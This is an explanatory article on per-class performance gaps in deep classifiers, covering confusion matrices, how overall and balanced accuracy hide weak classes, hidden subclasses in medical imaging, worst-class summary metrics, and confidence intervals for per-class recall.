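# Per-class performance gaps in deep classifiers: how overall accuracy hides them, how to measure them, and what they mean for safety

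## What overall accuracy leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list of labels, called classes. A deep classifier does this with a neural network of many layers, trained on examples that people have labelled, such as photographs labelled with the object they show, scans with a diagnosis, or chatbot messages marked safe or harmful. Developers then run the network on a test set of labelled examples that it never trained on. Overall accuracy is the share of test examples for which the network's label matches the human one.

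Most research on image classifiers has aimed at raising overall accuracy. *Classes Are Not Equal* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this work often overlooked whether a model performs evenly across its classes. A model can be right on nearly every example of one class and wrong on most examples of another, and still have the same overall accuracy as a model that spreads its mistakes evenly. These differences, called per-class performance gaps, are common. Developers can look for them by calculating accuracy separately for each class from the test results they already have.

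### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true class, how often the model predicted each class. Here is one for an invented test in which a camera system sorts 10,000 road images into cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

| True class | Predicted car | Predicted pedestrian | Predicted cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8,820 | 120 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Pedestrian | 60 | 720 | 20 | 800 |
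| Cyclist | 30 | 90 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 8,910 | 930 | 160 | 10,000 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. They add up to 9,620, so overall accuracy is 96.2%.

Reading along a row gives class recall, the share of examples of a class that the model labels correctly. Recall is 98% for cars (8,820 of 9,000), 90% for pedestrians (720 of 800) and 40% for cyclists (80 of 200). Reading down a column gives class precision, the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct. The model predicted "cyclist" 160 times and was right 80 times, so precision for cyclists is 50%. The Python library scikit-learn puts the true classes in the rows, while *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the predictions there. It is worth checking which layout a matrix uses, because a reader who mixes them up will swap recall and precision.

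A classifier can have high precision but low recall on the same class. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of each other class. Its "truck" predictions are usually right, but it misses the vast majority of actual trucks, mostly labeling them as automobiles. Someone who looked only at precision would think "truck" was one of the model's better classes.

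Precision also depends on how common the other classes are, as Opitz shows. In the road test, 60 of the 160 "cyclist" predictions are really cars. Those 60 are fewer than 1% of the cars, because the test set has so many cars. If the three classes had equal numbers of images and the model stayed the same, cyclist precision would rise from 50% to about 93%, while cyclist recall would stay at 40%. So recall is steadier for tracking one class across test sets, as long as the images within the class are of the same kind.

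### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

Every correct prediction belongs to exactly one true class. Overall accuracy is therefore the number of correct predictions in each class, added up over the classes and divided by the size of the test set, which is how *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) writes it. Let $N$ be the size of the test set, $n_k$ the number of examples in class $k$, and $c_k$ the number of those that the model gets right. Multiplying and dividing each term by $n_k$ gives

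$$\text{overall accuracy} \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k c_k \;=\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\times\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

The fraction $n_k/N$ is the class's share of the test set and $c_k/n_k$ is its recall. Overall accuracy is the sum of each class's share times its recall. The documentation of scikit-learn's *recall_score* puts it as "Weighted recall is equal to accuracy." For the road images:

0.90 × 98% + 0.08 × 90% + 0.02 × 40% = 88.2% + 7.2% + 0.8% = 96.2%

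Cyclists contribute 0.8 of the 96.2 percentage points of overall accuracy, and could contribute at most 2. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) notes that the average of the class precisions, weighted by how often the model predicts each class, equals the same overall accuracy. That average therefore also hides poor performance on rare classes.

Suppose the developers produce a new version of the model. Car recall rises from 98% to 99.5%, pedestrian recall stays the same, and cyclist recall falls to zero. The new version gets 135 more cars right and 80 fewer cyclists, so the number of correct answers rises to 9,675 and overall accuracy rises from 96.2% to 96.75%. A team that chooses between the versions on overall accuracy will choose the one that misses every cyclist. Because the test has 45 times as many cars as cyclists, a one-point gain in car recall offsets a 45-point loss in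 cyclist recall.

Overall accuracy is still a valid estimate of how often the model will be right on images that arrive in the same mix as the test set, and that may be all that matters if all mistakes are equally serious. But it depends on the mix as well as the model. Sigdel and Aygun (2013), in *Pacc*, describe a classifier that gets all 20 items of an easy class right and 10 of 30 items of a hard one, for an accuracy of 60%. With five times as many easy items in the test, accuracy rises to about 85%, even though the model and its recall on each class haven't changed. They also compare two classifiers that both score 80% on a test of 80 items of one class and 20 of another, although one gets half of the smaller class right and the other assigns every item to the larger class.

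### Balancing the classes does not remove the problem

An obvious fix is to use balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight by taking the plain average of the class recalls. For the original road model, this is (98 + 90 + 40) / 3 = 76%. Opitz describes balanced accuracy as the chance that the model is right when a class is picked at random and then an example is picked at random from that class. The new version of the road model scores only 63.2%, so in this case balanced accuracy does reveal the drop in cyclist recall.

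It does so because there are only three classes. Balanced accuracy is still an average, so each class counts for less as the number of classes grows. Balancing the test set doesn't help further, because overall accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when all classes are the same size. On a test set with 1,000 classes of equal size, a model that goes from 100% to 0% accuracy on one class loses only 0.1 percentage points on either measure, a change that most people would attribute to noise.

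The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes of equal size. In *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023) used ImageNet to test CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions. Its overall accuracy was 64.1%, but its recall was 0% on ten classes. Raising all ten to 100% would have added only one percentage point to overall accuracy. Cui and colleagues measured class recalls from 16% to 100% in an older network trained on ImageNet itself. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, still describe such gaps as a threat to safe deployment.

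Worst-class accuracy, the lowest class recall, does not shrink in this way. It is 40% for the original road model and 0% for the new version, whether there are two other classes or 999. The class gap, the highest recall minus the lowest, rises from 58 points to 99.5. But both figures can favor a poor model. A model with 41% recall on every class has a better worst-class accuracy than the original road model and a class gap of zero, yet it would be too inaccurate to use in a car.

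Some classes also matter more than others. The scikit-learn user guide cautions that the assumption behind an equal-weight average, that all classes are equally important, "is often untrue". In driving, cyclists matter more than a 2% share of the images would suggest. In an app that sorts holiday photographs, nobody may mind if the classifier gets one class almost entirely wrong. Someone has to decide how much each class matters from the consequences of mistakes, which per-class recall doesn't measure.

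A smaller problem is that people compute "balanced accuracy" in different ways. scikit-learn averages the class recalls, but its documentation notes that the literature has no firm consensus. One alternative takes the lower of precision and recall for each class and averages those. Another averages recall and specificity for each class, then averages over classes. Specificity is the share of examples outside a class that the model correctly keeps out of it. Kuhn's *Balanced accuracy*, a function for the statistics language R, also uses recall (also called sensitivity) and specificity. On the road table, averaging the recalls gives 76%, using the lower of precision and recall gives about 72%, and including specificity gives about 86%. Because the results can differ by about 14 points on the same confusion matrix, readers need to know which formula was used.

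### Two meanings of "per-class accuracy"

The phrase "per-class accuracy" is even more misleading. In most papers on image classification, it means class recall. Shao and colleagues use "class-wise accuracy" in this sense, as does *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) with "mean per-class Top-1 accuracy", where "top-1" means that only the model's first choice counts.

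Elsewhere the phrase can mean one-against-the-rest accuracy, which is how often the model is right about whether an example belongs to a given class. An example from any other class counts as a success as long as the model doesn't assign it to the given class, even if it picks the wrong one among the others. For a rare class, nearly all the successes are of this kind. If a class makes up 1% of the data and the model never predicts it, the model still scores 99% on that class. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* uses the same arithmetic to warn against accuracy on rare classes.

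In the road table, the model is right about "cyclist or not" for 80 cyclists and 9,720 other images, or 98.0% of all images. The same measure gives 97.3% for cars and 97.1% for pedestrians, so cyclists rank as the model's best class even though their recall is only 40%. If the new version never predicts "cyclist", it misses all 200 cyclists but no longer mistakes any of the other 9,800 images for one, so it still scores 98.0%.

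Averaging over the classes makes performance look even better. Each mistake counts as an error for two classes, the true one and the predicted one, and as a success for all the others, so a model with 1,000 classes that is wrong half the time averages 99.9%. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (2025), on AI-generated physics problems, defines accuracy this way, though it also defines averaged precision and recall. When a paper doesn't give its formula, readers can use the identity from earlier to check whether its per-class figures could be recalls. If they are, multiplying each figure by the class's share of the test set and adding the results must give the overall accuracy, apart from rounding.

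### Accuracy under attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. In a photograph, it can be too faint for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of examples still classified correctly under the worst perturbation that a stated attack finds within a stated size limit. The definition includes both the attack and the limit because a stronger attack or a larger limit can only lower the number. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarially perturbed examples to raise its robust accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a contest in which an attack looks for the perturbation that most increases the model's error, and training then adjusts the network to reduce the error on the perturbed input. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unperturbed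 inputs.

Robust accuracy is also an average over the test set, so the same identity holds, with each class's robust accuracy in place of its recall. This average is even less safe to rely on, because ordinary inputs may well arrive in roughly the same class mix as the test set, but an attacker can choose which class to target. Benz and colleagues warn that an attacker can target the most vulnerable class, which in autonomous driving could be "human". The same class can be the weakest in many models. In *GF-Score* (2026), "cat" was the least robust class in 13 of the 17 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For this reason, *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) reports results for the worst class and the worst fifth of the classes alongside the average, for both clean and perturbed images.

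### Classes and groups of people

The literature uses "fairness" for both classes and groups of people, which are easy to confuse. A class is something the model predicts, while a group, such as children or wheelchair users, consists of people who may appear in any class. A child can be a pedestrian in one image and a cyclist in the next. Cui and colleagues use "fairness" for evenness across classes, but acknowledge that the word more often concerns attributes such as gender, race or disability.

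A table of class recalls can hide a gap between groups within a class, because each recall is an average over those groups. Suppose that 700 of the 800 pedestrians in the road test are adults and 100 are children, and that the model recognises 92% of the adults and 76% of the children. It then recognises 644 adults and 76 children, or 720 pedestrians in all, so pedestrian recall is still 90%. To find the gap, someone has to record which pedestrians are children.

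## Breaking results down by class and summarising them

Breaking results down by class involves fixing the list of classes, counting predictions in a confusion matrix, calculating recall and precision for each class, sorting the classes by recall, and listing the pairs of classes most often confused. Choosing the list takes most of the judgment, because the table can show a failure only if the affected class is on the list.

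### From predictions to a sorted table

The list should include every class the model may meet in use, even those without test images, so that empty rows show which classes are untested. The table also needs a column for answers that match no class, to show how many of each class's errors are of this kind. An ordinary image classifier always picks from its list, but a multimodal language model, a chatbot-style model that accepts images, can give a label that isn't on it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on ImageNet photographs, in one version of the test with all 1,000 class names in the prompt. Earlier studies had counted any answer outside the list as wrong. Matching each of these answers to the class name closest in meaning raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 43.4% to 52.7%.

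For the invented road test, the sorted table looks like this:

| Class | Test images | Recall | Precision | Most often mistaken for | Largest source of false predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 200 | 40% | 50% | Pedestrian (90 images, 45% of cyclists) | Cars (60 images, 38% of "cyclist" predictions) |
| Pedestrian | 800 | 90% | 77% | Car (60 images, 7.5% of pedestrians) | Cars (120 images, 13% of "pedestrian" predictions) |
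| Car | 9,000 | 98% | 99% | Pedestrian (120 images, 1.3% of cars) | Pedestrians (60 images, 0.7% of "car" predictions) |

A report needs to list confusions in each direction because they are often lopsided. The model classifies 45% of cyclists as pedestrians, but only 2.5% of pedestrians as cyclists. The ranking also depends on whether it uses counts or shares. The largest confusion by count is cars taken for pedestrians, with 120 images, although it affects very few cars. Cyclists taken for pedestrians rank first by share of the true class, by a wide margin. Counts are more useful for estimating how often users will see a mistake, and shares for judging how the model handles a class. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 possible confusions, so a report can only print the top of each list.

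If the model never predicts a class, that class's precision is zero divided by zero. The table should mark it as undefined, because readers would take 0% to mean that the model predicted the class and was wrong every time.

### Merging classes into superclasses

To merge two classes, the tester adds their rows in the confusion matrix and then their columns. If pedestrians and cyclists become one superclass of vulnerable road users, the road model recognises 910 out of 1,000, a recall of 91%. The 110 confusions between the two classes no longer count as errors.

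Whether 91% is the right figure depends on what the car does with the label. If it brakes in the same way for cyclists and pedestrians, the important number is the 30 of 200 cyclists that the model mistakes for cars. If it uses the label to predict how fast someone will move, calling a cyclist a pedestrian is also an error, and the merged table doesn't show it. *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non hierarchically* gives the example of a system that recommends places. A user who asks for a Thai restaurant is better served by a Vietnamese restaurant than by a park, so recommending the Vietnamese restaurant should be penalised less. Scoring by superclass ("restaurant", "park") is a crude way to do this.

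Merging is also right when two labels mean the same thing. ImageNet has separate classes for "notebook computer" and "laptop", and Kisel and colleagues accept either answer for both. If the photographs in two such classes are of the same kind and a model answers "laptop" for 70% of them, its recall is 70% on laptops and 30% on notebooks. The two recalls add up to about 100% however good the model is, so the lower one can't be much above 50%. Duplicate labels can therefore keep worst-class accuracy low even when the model makes no meaningful mistakes.

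Merging classes can only remove errors, which makes it tempting after a bad result. The decision to merge should depend on what the labels mean and the consequences of confusing them, and should preferably be made before anyone has seen the recalls. The unmerged table should stay available.

### Splitting a class that hides a weak subclass

The opposite problem arises when a class is too broad. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for data with unrecognised subsets that may affect how well a model works. Its most worrying case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public set of chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained one. Most of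 the pneumothorax images therefore showed patients already under treatment, rather than the untreated patients who were in danger.

The model did much worse on pneumothorax cases without a chest drain than on those with one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax as a whole, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. A table with one row for pneumothorax would mostly have shown how well the model recognises patients who have already been treated.

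Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subclasses. In the first, schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels the test images with them. The training set can stay as it is. They applied this to a hip-fracture model whose recall was 98.1% on 643 fractures, and found that recall was 90.0% on subtle fractures and 91.1% on fractures of the femoral neck ("cervical" fractures). The method finds only the subclasses the expert thought to list, and labelling every subclass may be impossible in practice.

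The second way, error auditing, is to look through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist doing this noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. Error auditing takes less work, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subclass may produce too few mistakes for a pattern to appear.

The third is to have an algorithm search for weak subclasses. The usual approach clusters images with similar features, which are the numbers a network computes for each image just before its final decision. A cluster with an unusually high error rate may be a weak subclass. On the pneumothorax images, simple clustering produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of images had a drain and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On a set of limb X-rays, the clusters barely separated the known subclasses.

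*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) develops clustering into a method called GEORGE, which measures performance on weak subclasses and tries to improve it, without any subclass labels. GEORGE trains an ordinary model and clusters its features within each class. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, with extra steps to catch small clusters that standard algorithms miss. It then trains a second model to minimise the average loss on whichever cluster is currently doing worst.

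One test of GEORGE used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of water birds on water. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy overall but 63.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. GEORGE raised the worst-case accuracy to 76.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 95.7%. On CelebA, where the model had to sort faces into blond and not blond, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subclass (blond men) from 40.3% to 53.7%, while overall accuracy again fell by about a point. Training with the true subclass labels, instead of GEORGE's guesses, raised accuracy on the worst subclass to 89.3%. GEORGE brought no gain on a set of skin lesions.

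The clusters were useful for detecting performance gaps but understated their size. For the ordinary model on Waterbirds, accuracy was 76.8% on the worst cluster, compared with 63.3% on the true worst subclass and 97.3% overall. On CelebA, the figures were 56.7%, 40.3% and 95.7%. The clusters probably understated the gaps because they were impure. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of its members, and the easier faces raised its accuracy. The skin-lesion clusters were more useful for finding subclasses than for improving accuracy on them. In most runs, one cluster of benign lesions consisted largely of cases that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose, a subclass that the class labels did not record.

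Sohoni and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect clustering to work. A network's prediction depends only on its features, so if two subclasses had the same distribution of features, the model would perform equally well on both. Any performance gap therefore implies that the features differ. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues, however, that training pushes networks to ignore variations that are irrelevant to the label, such as how a scanner produced the image, and that these variations are often the ones that cause problems. The two arguments are compatible, because the features must differ if there is a performance gap, but the difference may be too small or too diffuse for an algorithm to detect a separate cluster. Finding no weak cluster is therefore only mild evidence that a class has no weak subclass.

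An easier option is to divide each class by whatever the records contain, such as age, sex or hospital. This is standard practice in medical imaging and worth doing, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* notes that it can't detect causes that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the data available to developers. The pneumothorax labels, for instance, did not include chest drains until a radiologist added them.

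Splitting a class makes sense when a subclass has different consequences from the rest, when the mistakes in the class look alike, or when the mix of cases in the class is likely to change once the model is in use. The pneumothorax case meets all three conditions. It meets the third because a hospital that used the model to find new cases would see few drains.

### What breakdowns of standard models found

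Cui and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown for models trained on balanced data. The table shows their results in percent. CLIP is "zero-shot" here, meaning it was not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

| Model | Test set | Overall accuracy | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.8 | 100 | 16 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 79.4 | 100 | 16 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 83.6 | 100 | 20 |
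| CLIP with ResNet-50, zero-shot | ImageNet | 59.8 | 100 | 0 |
| CLIP with ResNet-101, zero-shot | ImageNet | 62.3 | 100 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 79.8 | 98 | 51 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.7 | 98 | 57 |

ResNets are convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of an image, and ViT-B is a vision transformer, a newer design. ResNet-50's best class on ImageNet was "ostrich" and its worst was "screen". ImageNet also has a class called "monitor", so overlapping labels may partly explain the 16% figure.

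Cui and colleagues also split the ImageNet classes into thirds by how well ResNet-50 did on them. Going from ResNet-50 to ViT-B raised average recall most on the hard third, from 59.4% to 68.9%, compared with 93.1% to 95.4% on the easy third. However, the lowest class recall rose only from 16% to 20%, a difference of two images, since each class has 50 test images.

Their results on smaller, more specialised datasets show how much a model's starting point can matter. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 102 kinds of flower classified only 4.7% of its worst class correctly. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised that to 50%, and on aircraft models it raised worst-class accuracy from 9.0% to 39.3%. On 101 kinds of food, however, worst-class accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.4% with pretraining. Very large training sets did not remove the gap either. Cui and colleagues used the image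 generator Stable Diffusion as a zero-shot classifier on CIFAR-100, and its recall ranged from 11% to 99% across classes.

Precision seems to vary about as much as recall. In the same supplement, the "false positive" rates of ImageNet classes differ by up to 0.78 for ResNet-50. This rate is presumably the share of a class's predictions that are wrong, or one minus precision. If it were instead the share of all images from other classes, the model would be putting at least 78% of those images into one class, and it could not be right 77.8% of the time. If the rate is one minus precision, at least one class has a precision of 22% or less.

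CLIP's weakest classes also stayed weak with better prompts. Shao and colleagues found that putting the phrase "a photo of a" before each bare class name raised overall accuracy on ImageNet from 64.1% to 66.8%, and averaging over many such phrases raised it to 68.2%. Average recall on the worst five classes was zero each time. On the worst ten, it rose from 0% to 3.2% with the single phrase but fell to 1.2% with averaging, even though overall accuracy improved. Even a method that Shao and colleagues designed for the weakest classes raised average recall on the worst ten to only 5.2%.

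Different networks tend to be weak on the same classes. Benz and colleagues calculated the class recalls of several architectures and compared the resulting patterns by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two patterns have the same shape. On ImageNet, every pair of architectures scored above 0.88. The lowest score was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on CIFAR-100. Changing the optimiser, learning-rate schedule or weight decay used in training left the pattern almost unchanged, with similarities above 0.97.

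Cosine similarity can be misleading here, because two lists of recalls that are all close to 100% will score nearly 1 whatever their pattern. Benz and colleagues appear to have avoided this by comparing each class's deviation from the model's average. Two of their networks scored only 0.64 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that nearly any network classifies accurately, and the raw recalls could not have produced a score that low. With the average subtracted, cosine similarity is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so 0.88 is a strong correlation.

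A list of an old model's weak classes is therefore a good guide to which classes need checking in its replacement. A second network of a different design is a poor backup, since it will often fail on the same classes. The *GF-Score* comparison supports this, as "cat" was so often the least robust class. However, the networks in Benz and colleagues' study all learned from the same labelled images, and CLIP, which learned from captions on the web, may not share their weak classes. Cui and colleagues ranked the classes separately for CLIP, so their results don't show whether it does.

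### Whether the gap has narrowed

On average, class recalls have probably become more even as models have improved. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models and found a strong correlation between overall accuracy and what they call class balance. Class balance is the geometric mean of two values: 1 minus the standard deviation of the class recalls, and 1 minus the standard deviation of the model's average confidence on each class.

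This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some correlation is bound to appear. Recall can't exceed 100%, so recalls have less room to spread out as their average approaches that limit. The score also doesn't include the lowest recall, and it can be high because of the confidence figures alone. Vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, average 0.90 on class balance, against 0.79 for comparable standard models. But a model with the same average confidence on every class would score 0.90 even if its recalls had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. An average of 0.90 therefore doesn't mean that such models have no very weak classes, as the CLIP classes at 0% show.

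Evaluations of multimodal language models on ImageNet still concentrate on overall accuracy. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the images of 625 classes and tested 13 models on them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. They break down their main results by how the old and new labels differ, not by class. GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.4% on the original labels and 82.4% on the new ones. The best model, a conventional classifier called EVA-02, scored about 90% on both. Even at 90% accuracy, dozens of classes could still have a recall of zero. The new labels would also make a per-class breakdown more reliable, because with the old ones, some of a class's apparent weakness would come from labelling errors.

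It is therefore still unclear whether worst-class accuracy has risen in the models of 2025 and 2026, though checking this from existing predictions would take little work.

### Summary figures and what they hide

A table with 1,000 rows is too long to compare at a glance, so people reduce it to a few numbers. In an invented example with five classes, model A has recalls of 95, 94, 93, 92 and 46%, and model B has recalls of 85, 84, 83, 82 and 81%.

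| Figure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 46% | 81% |
| Mean of the worst two classes | 69.0% | 81.5% |
| Class gap | 49 points | 4 points |
| Standard deviation | 19.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Harmonic mean | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Geometric mean | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.095 | 0.010 |

Model A does better on balanced accuracy but worse on every other measure, partly because the example has only five classes, one of which has very poor results. On real data, the measures often rank models differently because each leaves out something different.

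Worst-class accuracy is the easiest to understand, but it describes a single class. It would still be 46% if all five of model A's classes were that bad. It is also noisy, particularly with few test images per class.

The mean recall of the worst $k$ classes, which Shao and colleagues write as worst@k, is steadier than the lowest recall alone. It depends heavily on $k$, so a tester who can choose $k$ after seeing the results can pick a value that makes the classifier look better. For CLIP with the averaged prompts, the worst 100 ImageNet classes had a mean recall of 21.3%, while the worst five had a mean of zero.

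The class gap depends only on the accuracies of the best and worst classes. On ImageNet the best class usually has 100% accuracy, as it does for every ImageNet model in Cui and colleagues' table, so the gap is 100 minus worst-class accuracy and adds no information beyond that accuracy.

The standard deviation uses every class. With $K$ classes, recalls $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and average recall $\bar r$, it is

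$$\text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

The standard deviation across classes can't distinguish a class that is unusually bad from one that is unusually good. Suppose one model has four classes with 76% recall and one with 36%, and another has four with 60% and one with 100%. Both have an average recall of 68%, a standard deviation of 16 points and a class gap of 40 points, but only the first model has a class that it gets wrong most of the time. The standard deviation can also be small when one of many classes fails completely. If 999 classes have a recall of 80% and one has a recall of zero, it is only 2.5 points.

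Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income. Applied to class recalls, it is the average difference between two classes, divided by twice the average recall:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|r_i-r_j|}{2K^2\,\bar r}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all recalls are equal. Like the standard deviation, it is the same for the two models that average 68%. It measures differences relative to the average, so recalls of 40% and 20% give the same coefficient as 80% and 40%. It also depends on whether it is computed from recalls or error rates. Model A's recalls have a coefficient of 0.095, which suggests near-equality, but its error rates of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 54% have a coefficient of 0.50. A Gini coefficient therefore cannot be interpreted unless its source states which was used.

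The harmonic and geometric means are averages that give more weight to low recalls:

$$\text{HM}=\frac{K}{\frac{1}{r_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{r_K}}\qquad\qquad \text{GM}=\sqrt[K]{r_1\times\dots\times r_K}$$

*No One Left Behind* (Du and Wu, 2023) illustrates the difference with recalls of 1% and 99%. Their ordinary mean is 50%, their geometric mean 10% and their harmonic mean 2%. For model A, raising the weak class's recall by one point adds 0.56 points to the harmonic mean, while raising the best class's recall by one point adds 0.13. Either change adds 0.2 points to balanced accuracy.

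Du and Wu argue for judging models by the lowest class recall and the harmonic mean of the class recalls. They work on long-tailed recognition, where some classes have many training images and others very few. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, they compared five published methods with average accuracies from 42% to 51%. The lowest class recall was between 2% and 5% for all five and showed no clear trend. Ranking the methods by harmonic mean instead of accuracy changed their order. For example, RIDE had a higher accuracy than LADE (48.6% versus 44.4%) but a lower harmonic mean (23.9% versus 32.6%).

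Researchers in this field usually group classes by whether they have many, a medium number of, or few training images, and report the average recall of each group. Du and Wu object that these averages can hide a class with zero recall, and that classes with few training images aren't always the weak ones. They assume that all classes are equally important, which they say holds in real applications. Where it doesn't, improving a weak class that nobody needs will still raise the harmonic mean.

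The harmonic mean's larger drawback is that a single class with a recall of zero makes it zero, however good the other classes are. The same is true of the geometric mean. Du and Wu deal with this by replacing zero with 0.001, or 0.1%. For the model with 999 classes at 80% and one at zero, that gives a harmonic mean of 44.5%, while replacing zero with 0.0001 would give 8.9%. If the model got one of the failed class's 50 test images right, it would need no replacement and the harmonic mean would be 77.0%. The geometric mean is less sensitive to the substitute, at about 79% with either value, but for the same reason the failed class barely lowers it.

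Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues argue in *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* (2022) that no single number is enough to summarise performance, even on a fixed test set. They propose a range of worst-case metrics that testers can calculate from an existing test set. Some also have superclass versions, which can reveal a weakness shared by several related classes. For instance, if a model has mediocre recall on all 20 tool classes, none of them may be the worst class, but "tools" could still be the worst superclass.

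### Figures to report together

With a few dozen classes, it is simplest to print the whole table of recall, precision and number of test images for each class, along with the main confusions. With hundreds of classes, the table can go in a downloadable file, and the text can give a few summary figures instead.

The summary should include overall accuracy with the class mix of the test set, balanced accuracy, and worst-class accuracy with the class's name and number of test images. Readers need the name to tell whether the weak class is a duplicated label or a safety-critical one such as cyclists. The summary should also include the mean accuracy of the worst $k$ classes, with $k$ fixed in advance, and the number of classes below a stated recall, such as 50%. These two figures show whether the worst class is an isolated case. For model A, the summary would give a balanced accuracy of 84.0%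 and one class at 46%, with the next lowest at 92%.

The standard deviation and the Gini coefficient are optional, and neither should appear without balanced accuracy. The harmonic mean is most useful for ranking many models automatically, provided the report explains how it handles classes with zero accuracy. None of these figures is enough to choose between models A and B, because the choice depends on how much users need the class at 46%. A may be better if they rarely need it, but B is clearly better if that class is the reason they bought the system.

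## How many test examples a per-class figure needs

A class's recall on a test set is only an estimate of its true recall, the share the model would get right over an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. In Cui and colleagues' breakdown, the ResNet-50 scored 16% on "screen" by getting 8 of 50 photographs right. With 50 other photographs of screens, it might have got 5 or 12 right. Luck hardly affects overall accuracy on ImageNet, which is measured on 50,000 images, but it can noticeably change a class's recall, which is measured on only 50.

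### The interval for one class

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that, over many repeated tests, would capture the true value 95% of the time. If a model has recall $r$ on $n$ test images of a class, the Wilson interval for that class has the limits

$$\frac{r+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula comes from taking each possible true recall $p$, working out the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ it would produce, and keeping $p$ if the observed recall lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For 8 out of 50, the limits are 8.3% and 28.5%. The model is clearly bad at screens, but it could be recognising one in twelve or more than one in four.

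Many papers use a simpler interval, $r \pm 1.96\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, known as the Wald or normal-approximation interval. It is least reliable when $r$ is close to 0 or 1, and testers of weak classes most need a good interval near 0. CLIP, for example, scored 0% on some ImageNet classes. For a score of 0 out of 50, the Wald interval has zero width, which implies that the true recall is exactly zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) uses Wilson intervals because its classifiers had error rates close to zero.

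The simpler interval is also too narrow away from the extremes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 20,000 test sets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian interval did well even on small test sets, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often labelled "exact", contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time but is wider than necessary (about 7% to 29% for the screens). The Python library SciPy calculates both the Wilson and the Clopper–Pearson interval.

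This table gives 95% Wilson intervals for three observed recalls.

| Test images in the class | Observed 50% | Observed 80% | Observed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30–70% | 58–92% | 84–100% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 67–89% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 71–87% | 96–100% |
| 500 | 46–54% | 76–83% | 99.2–100% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 77–82% | 99.6–100% |

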